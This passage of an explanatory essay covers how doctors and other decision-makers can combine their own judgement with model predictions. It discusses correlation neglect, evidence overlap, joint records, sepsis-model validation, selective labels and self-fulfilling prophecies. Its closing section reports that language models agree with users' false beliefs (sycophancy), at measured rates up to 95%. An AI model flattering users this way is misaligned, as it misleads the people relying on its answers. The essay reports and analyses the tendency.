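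Peng and colleagues prove the general result by constructing such situations for a given rule. If the rule sometimes overrules the doctor, they start with a case in which it does so and make its answer wrong. They then add just enough cases that the doctor can't distinguish from this one to keep her calibrated, and do the same for the model. In the resulting situation, the rule is less accurate than the doctor and no more accurate than the model. They construct another situation in which the rule is less accurate than the model, and mixing the two situations makes it less accurate than both.

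### How much a worst case matters

The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some setting, but not how often. A real hospital's patients aren't selected to make a particular formula fail, so averaging may work well in most settings. The theorem also covers only rules that use the probabilities alone. A doctor who understands why the model gave 80%, and knows that an old scar could have caused the shadow it detected, has a better basis for a decision than a formula provides.

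The result also depends on counting right and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues note that the average of two predictions never has a higher expected squared error than the worse of the two. At North Hospital, the doctor and the model each have a Brier score of 0.140, and their average has 0.132. Averaging improves the probabilities but makes the yes-or-no answers worse, because the 20 cases on which the doctor and the model disagree are all negative and get an average of 65%, above the 50% threshold. A doctor who used the average with a 70% threshold would be right about all 20.

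How much averaging helps depends on how the two parties' information combines. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an extreme case in which two experts each see the result of a different fair coin flip and must predict whether the coins landed differently. Each expert can only answer 50%, which is calibrated, and no formula can produce a better prediction from those two answers. If the experts told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

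Neyman and Roughgarden assume, roughly, that each new piece of information adds less the more one already has. Under this assumption, averaging two experts' predictions gives at least 70.6% of the reduction in squared error, relative to predicting the base rate, that someone with all their information could achieve. Picking one expert at random guarantees only 50%. Someone who also knows the base rate can guarantee 76% by moving the average further away from it.

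This assumption is often plausible when a doctor and a model look at much the same evidence, but it fails in the bedside example. The model's number alone improves the Brier score by 0.01 over giving every patient the base rate of 70%, and so does the sign alone. Using both improves it by 0.06. Private information of this kind is the most valuable to combine with a prediction, but averaging combines them poorly.

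### Certainty, independence and a joint record

The no-free-lunch theorem has an exception when the model is certain. If a calibrated model gives 100%, every such case is positive, so the doctor's own information can't change the probability in the way that the sign could change 80% to 20%. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough for this guarantee, and certainty is hard to establish. A model that was right all 1,000 times it gave 100% could still have an error rate of about three in 1,000 on such predictions.

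Another exception is when the mistakes are independent. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But a doctor and a model looking at the same X-ray can easily make the same mistake, so nobody can simply assume independence. At North Hospital, a doctor who assumed that the two opinions were independent given the true answer would combine 90%, 40% and the base rate into a probability of about 69%. She would answer yes in all 20 disagreements and be wrong each time.

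Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much shared error a person can tolerate when she doesn't know exactly how accurate the model is. In their main setup, person and model each estimate an unknown quantity with normally distributed errors. If she knew how her estimates, the model's and the truth vary together, any new information in the model's prediction would help her. If she knows only a minimum for how closely the model tracks the truth, she can be sure of an improvement only if

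shared error < model's minimum covariance with the truth × share of noise in her own estimates

Shared error is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible. If the minimum is 0.5 and noise makes up a fifth of the variance in her estimates, the shared error must be below 0.1. The more accurate she is, the less shared error she can tolerate. The condition always holds if the minimum is above zero and their errors tend to go in opposite directions.

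GPT-5's errors mostly went in the same direction as people's. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between them on questions from ForecastBench and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. When they prompted the model to look for what people might have missed, only one prompt on one dataset made the correlation negative. The figure of 0.96 probably exaggerates the problem, because two forecasters who both give 50% for a coin toss make identical errors without either copying the other. The human forecasts in that comparison were also strangely poor, with about twice the squared error of someone who always answers 50%.

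When neither certainty nor independence applies, the doctor needs a record that shows the doctor's judgement, the model's prediction and the outcome for each case. A few cases where the two disagreed and the outcome is known would be enough to tell North Hospital from South Hospital. Separate data on the doctor's accuracy and the model's accuracy can't distinguish the hospitals, because those figures are identical at both.

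The joint record also has to contain her judgement in enough detail. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that common methods of combining a person's answer with a model's probabilities lose some of what the person knows. These methods use a single answer, so a "no" from a doctor who is 45% confident of illness counts the same as a "no" from one who is 5% confident. The paper also examines systems that choose, case by case, between the person's answer and the model's. Choosing well requires working out where each is better, which can't be fully done if the person relies on information the system doesn't have.

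To collect the record, the doctor has to write down her probability before she sees the model's, because afterwards hers is no longer independent of it. She may also need many patients. In the bedside example, 20 patients in each cell are enough to tell a risk of 20% from one of 80%. To tell 50% from 60%, she would need about 200 patients with the sign at each stated probability. Only one patient in five has the sign, so she would need about 2,000 patients in total. If the hospital replaces the model in the meantime, she may have to start again.

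Some outcomes are never recorded. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, and a doctor learns whether a treatment works only if she gives it. When the decision-maker chooses not to act, the record can't show whether the model's recommendation to act was correct.

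## How far should a person move towards the model?

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of a disease that affects 10% of similar patients, and a model that has not seen the doctor's estimate also gives 30%. Each estimate is evidence that this patient is more likely to be ill than most similar patients. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, together they justify a probability of about 62%, whereas averaging them would leave the doctor at 30%. How far she should move depends on how much of the model's evidence she already has.

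### Combining two probabilities

The calculation is easiest in odds. The base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and an opinion of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Dividing the opinion's odds by the base-rate odds gives the likelihood ratio of whatever moved the doctor from 10% to 30%, which is about 3.86. The model's opinion has the same likelihood ratio. Multiplying both by the base-rate odds gives 1/9 × 3.86 × 3.86, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. In general,

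combined odds = (doctor's odds × model's odds) / base-rate odds

Both opinions already include the base rate, so without the division she would count it twice. The answer therefore depends on the base rate as well as the two opinions. If half of all such patients were ill, an opinion of 30% would be evidence against the disease, and two such opinions would together justify a probability of only 16%.

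The formula is correct only if the doctor's opinion and the model's prediction are independent given the outcome. This means that among ill patients, knowing the doctor's opinion doesn't help to predict what the model will output, and the same is true among healthy patients. A doctor who has only felt the patient's abdomen and a model that has only a blood sample might come close to this, but a doctor and a model that use the same X-ray will not.

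### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has even odds of being ill, and an X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in the ill as in the healthy. The doctor sees the shadow and moves to 80%. The model detects the same shadow and also gives 80%. The right answer is still 80%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow. If the doctor treats them as independent, she multiplies 4 by 4 and gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A surgeon who wants to be 90% sure before operating would then go ahead, although one in five of these patients is healthy.

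Usually the person and the model share only some of their evidence. Say the doctor has also heard a cough with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the model has also used a blood test with a ratio of 3. Her odds are then 8 to 1 and the model's are 12 to 1. Multiplying them gives 96 to 1, or 99%, but this counts the shadow twice. Dividing by the shadow's ratio of 4 gives the correct 24 to 1, or 96%. To do this, she has to know which evidence the model used and how much weight it gave to the part they share. She can often find out from the manufacturer which evidence the model used, but she can rarely find out the weight.

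Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive a rule for a person who knows only roughly how much evidence she shares with the model. They treat evidence as a large number of small cues, some held by the person and some by the model. They use logarithms of likelihood ratios, which can be added when the evidence is separate. If the person and the model have equally strong evidence and share a fraction λ of it, she should give each logarithm a weight of 1/(1 + λ). This means she adds the two in full if there is no overlap and averages them if the overlap is complete.

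| Share of the model's evidence that the doctor already has | Both say 30%, base rate 10% | Both say 80%, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% |
| Half | 40% | 86% |
| All | 30% | 80% |

Sometimes a person can decide without even a rough idea of the overlap. In the middle column, a doctor with a treatment threshold of 20% should treat however large the overlap is, while a doctor with a threshold of 50% should treat only if the overlap is small. The range assumes that evidence combines as it does in the cue model, but the bedside sign in the previous section did not combine that way.

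When one party has more evidence than the other, the weights become unequal. If the model has every cue that the doctor has and others besides, she should give her own opinion no weight and adopt the model's answer, so preemption is correct in this special case. If she instead has every cue that the model has, she should ignore its answer.

### Why a better model can add little

Amin and colleagues define the overlap coefficient as the share of a model's cues that the person already has. Because of this overlap, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its marginal value, which is how much it could improve on the person's own decision. Suppose a doctor goes by ten signs. An old model picks up five signs, four of which she has already seen, and a new model picks up ten, nine of which she has already seen. The new model has twice as much evidence and will do much better on a benchmark, but each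 model gives her only one new sign.

Amin and colleagues think that models don't usually progress this way. If models keep picking up cues at random from the same pool of data, the overlap should stay about the same, because a doctor who knows 60% of the pool will know about 60% of whatever any model takes from it. Overlap would then depend more on the field than on the model, and better models would keep adding something new. Kong and colleagues later estimated the overlap for two language models answering the same kinds of quiz question, and found 13% for the weaker model and 7% for the stronger one. It also varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. Overlap does seem to depend on the subject, but it also depends on the model.

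### How an informative prediction can do harm

For squared error and similar measures, Amin and colleagues prove that

benefit of seeing a prediction = its marginal value − the loss from using it wrongly

The first term is never negative, but the second can be larger. The table applies their formulas to a doctor estimating a quantity, such as the size of a tumour. She and the model are equally precise, and the squared error would be 1 with no evidence.

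| Overlap | Doctor alone | With the model, used perfectly | With the model, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

At 30% overlap, correlation neglect barely raises her error. At 90%, using the prediction correctly could lower her error by about 0.01, but neglecting the correlation raises it by 0.03. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because she is using the wrong likelihood ratio.

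A doctor can become less accurate by moving towards a model's prediction if this gives some of her own evidence too much weight. Suppose the prediction is based on four of the ten signs she has already seen. If she treats it as new evidence, she counts those four signs twice and the other six once. In the cue model, this lowers her accuracy from 84% to 83%. The loss is small, but it occurs even though the model's predictions are good evidence for anyone who has not seen the patient.

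Amin and colleagues also work out whether the person alone, the model alone, or the person with the model's help would do best as models improve, if people kept neglecting the overlap. With an overlap below one half, even a weak model helps the person, but a strong enough model does better alone than the person does with its help. With a medium overlap, a weak model does harm, a better one helps, and a still better one does best alone. With a high overlap, showing the person the prediction is never the best choice. The table gives an example of each case for a doctor whose own evidence halves her initial uncertainty. The numbers are the precision of the model's evidence divided by the precision of hers.

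| Overlap | Doctor alone does best | Doctor with the model does best | Model alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

For this doctor, the high-overlap pattern starts at 75%. She still makes the final decision, so "model alone" means she would do best to adopt the model's answer unchanged.

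### Do people go on making the same mistake?

Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently good model will always do better alone. They state that this assumes "stagnant human use of AI", and they leave learning to future work. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because someone who used the prediction perfectly would never do worse than the model, however good it became. The whole last column of the table is therefore due to people's mistakes.

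People neglect correlation in some settings. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann on how people combine several sources, and a study of radiologists. But underweighting the model seemed to be the main mistake in ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered quiz questions before and after seeing a language model's response. When Kong and colleagues fitted their own model to the data, they found that workers gave the language model's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with help. Those who had GPT-4o reached 85%, while GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap, but the overlap was too small to learn much more about how workers treated it.

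The figure of a quarter probably makes the workers look worse than they were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the model's evidence by how often it got a question right in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one response, so they couldn't tell whether the model was nearly always right on that question or right half the time, and they should have given its answer less weight than someone who could. The researchers also simulated a rule that combined each worker's confidence with the model's record. It would have added 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, but with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read and judge the model's reasoning.

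Giving a model too little weight can be useful. Kong and colleagues consider people who entirely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the model's. They show that a weak model starts to do harm at 50% overlap if these people trust it fully, but not until 75% if they give it half weight. Training people to trust a model more could therefore make their decisions worse if they still count shared evidence twice.

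One experiment suggests that people pick up habits from a model. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a type linked to cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. They then practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, and afterwards worked without it. In the group that had seen cautious probabilities from the model, calibration error, measured as in the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration did not improve in the other two groups, one of which had seen well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to certain, and the other only yes-or-no answers.

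The novices who improved had mainly learned to give less extreme numbers. Their accuracy improved no more than that of the other groups, and the task didn't require them to learn which evidence they shared with the model. A doctor could learn about overlap more directly by keeping a tally of outcomes. If she finds that about 80% of the patients for whom she and the model both said 80% were ill, rather than 94%, she knows that agreement adds little. Around 50 such patients would usually be enough to distinguish between those two rates.

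### Finding out whether a person adds anything

A hospital may want to know what the doctor adds to the model's predictions, as well as what the model adds to her judgement. She may notice things that the model misses even if she is less accurate than it is, so comparing their accuracy does not answer this question.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, argue that if a doctor can tell better than chance which of two patients with identical X-rays is ill, she must have information that is not in the image. Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so their method groups patients whom the available models cannot tell apart. Within such a group, no model's predictions correlate more than slightly with the outcome. If the doctor's judgements still correlate with it, they add information that the models' predictions lack, and a simple formula that predicts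 the outcome from her judgement, fitted separately in each group, will have a lower squared error than any of the models.

Eight models from a public competition and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. All eight models gave a positive answer for 148 patients, almost 30% of the total. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106.

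That radiologist would have been right about 107 of the 148 patients, and the models were right about 106, so replacing the models' answers with the radiologist's would barely improve accuracy. The radiologist's opinion is more useful as evidence than as a replacement. A "no" lowers the probability of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%, and a "yes" raises it to 79%. This would change the decision of anyone whose threshold lies between 49% and 79%.

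A majority of five other radiologists decided the verdict on each X-ray, so the three may have seemed to add information partly because radiologists tend to agree with one another. The result also depends on which models were tested, since a better model might detect whatever the radiologists saw. In a second test, people looked at photos of teams and guessed whether each team had solved an escape-room puzzle. The most accurate group of people was right 67% of the time, and a model that used 33 features of the photos was right 72% of the time. People's guesses still helped predict which teams had solved the puzzle within every set of photos that the model treated alike.

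Guo and colleagues measure the same thing in terms of decisions. They fit one predictor of the outcome to the model's output alone and another to the output together with the person's judgement. They then find the best action for each case according to each predictor, and the difference in average payoff is what the person adds. Swapping the model and the person in this calculation gives what the model adds. Both calculations need a joint record. When they compared five X-ray models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests as the outcome, the models and the reports each added information to the other. Blood tests are a better standard than a panel of radiologists because they don't depend on how anyone reads the image.

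People do not always use the new information a model gives them. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess house prices, then showed them a model's estimate and let them revise. Of two models with nearly the same accuracy, one used two features of the houses that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, so it could in theory add about twice as much to people's guesses. In practice, it reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. When the display highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. In data from another study, on spotting faked videos, a model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, but the judgements of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%.

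### Reaching agreement through conversation

A doctor and a model can exchange estimates even though the doctor can't type in how a patient's abdomen feels and the model can't show her the thousands of earlier cases behind its prediction. In the protocol of Collina and colleagues, the model gives a probability, the doctor replies with her own, the model revises its probability in light of hers, and so on until the two are close. Each estimate conveys some of the unstated evidence behind it.

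This works if both sides satisfy conversation calibration, which means that each estimate is calibrated given the other side's last estimate. For example, when the model has just estimated 80% and the doctor replies 20%, 20% of those cases must turn out positive. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates in every round. A doctor who knew the table for the bedside sign would meet this condition, but the doctor who applied the sign's general likelihood ratio would fail it by replying 63% when the true rate was 20%.

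Collina and colleagues prove that if both sides meet the condition, then in all but a fraction δ of cases they come within ε of each other after at most

1/(ε²δ) rounds

A reply that is calibrated given the previous estimate lowers the average squared error by the average squared distance between the two. As long as the two estimates are more than ε apart in more than a fraction δ of conversations, each round therefore lowers the error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at 1 or less, so it can fall by that much at most 1/(ε²δ) times, which is 1,000 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. For a yes-or-no outcome, a calibrated first estimate has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so the same argument gives 250 rounds.

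No doctor will exchange even 250 messages about one patient, but the bound is a worst case and does not grow with the amount or complexity of the evidence. Every round of real disagreement makes the estimates more accurate. If the two sides exchange only the action they would take, such as "treat" or "wait", the bound falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in the example.

Faster agreement can mean that the parties share less information. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the first party's evidence justifies a probability of 70%, and the second party's evidence lowers it to 55%. The first party also holds a further piece of evidence that makes sense only alongside the second's, and this lowers the probability to 45%. If they exchange probabilities, they reach 45%. If they exchange actions with a threshold of 50%, the first says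 yes at 70%, the second also says yes at 55%, and the first never learns that the estimate has dropped. They then agree on the wrong action, which happens a quarter of the time in this set-up.

Even an exchange of probabilities can end too early. The two experts in the previous section, who each saw one coin and had to say whether the coins differed, would both say 50% and agree at once. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) works out when agreement pools what the two sides know. Roughly, whenever the combined evidence could improve on a constant guess, at least one side's own evidence must improve on it slightly. The coins fail this condition because seeing only one of them doesn't help predict whether they differ. Each side must also do at least as well as the best simple rule based on its own evidence, for every pair of successive estimates. If both conditions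 hold, the final estimates are as accurate as the best rule from a given class that uses both sides' evidence.

### Can people meet the condition?

The condition is easier for the model to meet than for the person. Collina and colleagues give a procedure that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets it over many conversations, regardless of who the other party is. They also prove that an ideal Bayesian with correct initial beliefs would meet the condition, and point out that meeting it requires much less than ideal reasoning.

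This requirement would still be hard for a doctor to meet. The novices who judged blood cells were far from calibrated even after 100 pictures with the right answer shown each time, and their task involved no conversation. In a conversation, the doctor would have to be calibrated separately for each number the model might have just given. If both give their numbers to the nearest 10%, there are about 100 possible pairs in each round. With 50 cases for each pair, just checking her calibration in one round would take about 5,000 patients.

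A doctor can also meet the condition, but defeat its purpose, by always repeating a calibrated model's number. Her estimates are then calibrated given that number, and the conversation ends at once. She does no worse than the model, but whatever she knew about the patient goes unused. The stricter condition from 2025 rules this out because it requires her estimates to be at least as good as those she could make from her own evidence. Quick agreement between a doctor and a model therefore doesn't show that they have combined the information each had.

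Software could help by correcting her numbers. If the joint record shows that patients are ill 70% of the time when the model says 60% and she replies 90%, a program can pass on 70% instead. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of correction on pairs of language models that each saw half of a maze and had to solve it together. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. When the researchers corrected each probability using past results and the previous message, average success after four rounds at least doubled. With one of the models, though, simply excluding moves that are rarely correct worked about as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with sharing evidence. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) instead constrains the model, by controlling which sets of possible answers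 it offers the person.

Nobody in these experiments corrected a person's numbers during a conversation, so it is unclear how well this would work with doctors. They may answer differently once they know a program adjusts their answers, which would make the correction out of date. A single exchange is more realistic. The doctor writes down her estimate, sees the model's, and looks up in the joint record how often patients with that pair of numbers turned out to be ill. She needs this record more than a long conversation because no fixed formula for combining two opinions is safe in every setting.

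## When does a good track record fail to carry over to the case at hand?

A joint record shows how well a doctor and a model judged past patients. When the doctor relies on that record for the next patient, she assumes that the model's predictions are still as good evidence as they were. That assumption can become false even if nobody changes the model, and some records are misleading from the start.

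### Different patients

A model's predictions often become worse evidence when it moves to a new hospital, or when the patients at the old one change. Statisticians call this distribution shift. In the mildest form, only the base rate changes. The flag in the first worked example raises the probability of disease to 47% where one patient in ten is sick, but to only 14% in a clinic where one in fifty is. The likelihood ratio is still 8, so a doctor who knows her clinic's base rate can correct for this herself. That correction is not enough if the error rates change too, for instance because many patients without the disease have other serious illnesses that also trigger the flag.

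Both changes appear in a test of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each using a copy of the model's second version tuned on its own past patients. For each system, they found the score cut-off that flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from their published rates.

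| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients without sepsis who get a flag | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | about 3.5 | about 5 | about 10 | about 15 |
| Patients who develop sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

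A flag was about four times as strong as evidence of sepsis at MetroHealth as it was in Michigan. But a flagged patient was most likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where the disease was most common. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept waiting for a score of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and the results at the four health systems matched or nearly matched that. The AUROC therefore carried over well, but a hospital can't use it to determine which cut-off to choose or what a flag means there. The first version's AUROC carried over less well, ranging in outside tests from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision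 Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

A flag's meaning also depends on the period it covers. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay. But only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cut-off came within four hours of its onset, so a doctor who takes an alert to mean that sepsis is imminent will nearly always be wrong.

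Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. The hospital can run the model for a while without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with patients' outcomes. This takes many patients when the disease is rare. At MetroHealth's rate, 1,000 visits include about 18 cases of sepsis, so chance alone typically moves the measured share of cases the model catches by 12 percentage points. With 15,000 visits, it moves that share by about three. Checking the alert rate is quicker because it doesn't require outcomes. Based on the published rates, the model flagged about 19% of patients in Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth. If a hospital expects 5% and gets 19%, something differs from the test, but the alert rate can't show whether the patients are sicker or the model is worse.

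A language model's track record often fails to carry over because the new question takes a different form. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 medical cases, revealing the findings over several messages. The models chose the right diagnosis 76.9% of the time from a list of options, but named it 57.0% of the time without one. On a set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. A doctor who asks "what is this?" supplies no options, so a multiple-choice exam score overstates how often the model will give her the right answer. A test can also mislead if a model's effort depends on how people frame the task, because a doctor may frame it differently.

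### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A model can learn only from cases with a known outcome, and earlier decisions often determine which outcomes are known. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate this problem, known as selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, lending and other fields.

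Suppose 100 defendants have the same data in the files a model uses. The judge talks to them in court and releases the 60 who seem reliable, of whom 12 fail to return. If the judge had released the other 40 too, 24 of them would have failed to return. The model is trained only on the 60, so it predicts a 20% risk for everyone with such a file. Any test on recorded outcomes will confirm that it is calibrated, but if everyone were released, the rate would be 36% among all 100 and 60% among the 40 now in jail.

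*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on defendants whom earlier judges released estimates the risk for released defendants with a given file, not for everyone with that file. The earlier judges also used information that isn't in the file, and this affected who ended up in the data. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for a new defendant. A judge who would release the defendant anyway can take that figure roughly at face value. But a judge who has met the defendant and has doubts can't treat it as a reason for release, because the people who raised such doubts are the ones missing from the data.

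If nobody knows anything about the 40 people in jail, the true rate could be not just 20% but anywhere from 12%, if all of them would have returned, to 52%, if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same difficulty in judging whether an algorithm would improve on human decisions. If the earlier decision-maker saw information that isn't in the record, the data may support only a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, and that every such group included some people whose outcomes are known.

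The sepsis test has a similar gap. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a case, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to flag them is scored as correct. The researchers also had to leave out patients who met the definition within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the developer recommends hiding scores at that stage. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If we count them as missed, the share of cases caught in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

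An institution can first check what share of cases has a known outcome at each level of stated probability. If 95% of the outcomes are known, the missing cases can change the rate by at most five percentage points, but if only 60% are known, as in the bail example, they can change the conclusion. The institution can then collect some of the missing outcomes, for example by testing a random sample of patients whom nobody suspected of being ill.

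Some outcomes are too risky to collect, since no court will release a defendant it considers dangerous just to improve its data. *Learning under selective labels* suggests that a model learn from the experts' decisions where they are very confident, and from outcomes elsewhere. Such a method did best in most of the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which drew on a child-abuse hotline that finds out the outcomes only of reports it follows up. But if all the experts share a prejudice, a model that learns from their agreement will learn the prejudice too.

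### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk of death for each of 100 patients. A scarce treatment would cut the risk to 50%, but the doctors take the prediction as a sign that these patients are beyond help and withhold the treatment. Eighty of them die, so the model was perfectly calibrated for this group, even though treatment would have saved 30 of them.

The doctors misread the 80% as the patient's risk with or without treatment, when it was the risk without treatment. Their decision should have depended on how much the treatment would lower the risk, which the model did not estimate. The model would give the same number for a patient whose 80% risk no treatment could change.

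Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that if doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of it, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. Some of these patients might have recovered, but the record can't show which. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of life support called ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. This rule might exclude certain stem-cell transplant patients. Even if ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't notice, because none of them would receive it.

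Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if its use makes some group of patients worse off while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In their example, a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy reserves it for patients with the best predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

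Suppose the centre used to give radiotherapy to all its patients, and that of 100 with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, 60 and 40 respectively survived for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast tumours survive. If the centre follows the model and stops treating fast tumours, 20 more patients die, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

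A calibration check would reveal the harm here, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for models that use one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated everyone alike. If such a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it in this setting, it has not changed any treatment decision that affected outcomes.

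That seems to conflict with the 80% example, where the model was calibrated and 30 patients died unnecessarily. But the 80% figure must have come from patients who hadn't received the treatment either, perhaps because the hospital did not yet have it, so using the model didn't change this group's care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues define harm by comparison with the time before the model, so they wouldn't count this as harmful, even though the treatment would have saved 30 of these patients.

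Worse accuracy can be a good sign for the same reason. If the doctors treat the 100 patients and 50 die, the model's predicted 80% risk of death looks 30 points too high because the prediction helped to save 30 people. If a hospital then retrained the model on these outcomes, the model would predict a 50% risk, and the hospital might conclude that such patients no longer needed the treatment.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that affect what they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which traces the field to Perdomo and colleagues, shows that a model can be calibrated in every group on the outcomes it helps bring about and still have the highest expected loss of any model. Calibration therefore doesn't show which of two self-confirming forecasts is better. If a bank fails whenever depositors expect it to fail and survives whenever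 they expect it to survive, forecasts of a 100% and a 0% chance of failure are both perfectly calibrated.

Before acting on a predicted risk, a doctor can ask what treatment the patients in the model's data received. To decide whether to treat, she needs estimates of the risk with and without treatment. An institution can best test the model with an experiment. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients do. If that isn't possible, a hospital can track treatments and outcomes for important groups of patients before and after it introduces the model, although other changes at the same time may distort the comparison.

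### Answers that lean towards the user

Language models tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, even when it is false, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model's agreement with the user is therefore weak evidence, even if the model is very accurate when nobody has given it an opinion.

Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the model. The model agrees with 90% of true opinions and 80% of false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125. This raises her odds from 1.5 to about 1.7, a probability of 63%. If she mistakes the model for an independent adviser who agrees with 90% of true opinions and only 10% of false ones, she will use a likelihood ratio of 9 and end up 93% sure. The same model's disagreement is much more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 10/20, or one half, and should lower her probability to 43%.

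An 80% rate of agreement with false opinions is within the range researchers have measured. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, and the worst model did so 95.1% of the time. Even if these models agreed with every true opinion, agreement from the average one could raise the doctor's 60% to only about 70%, and agreement from the worst could raise it to only about 61%.

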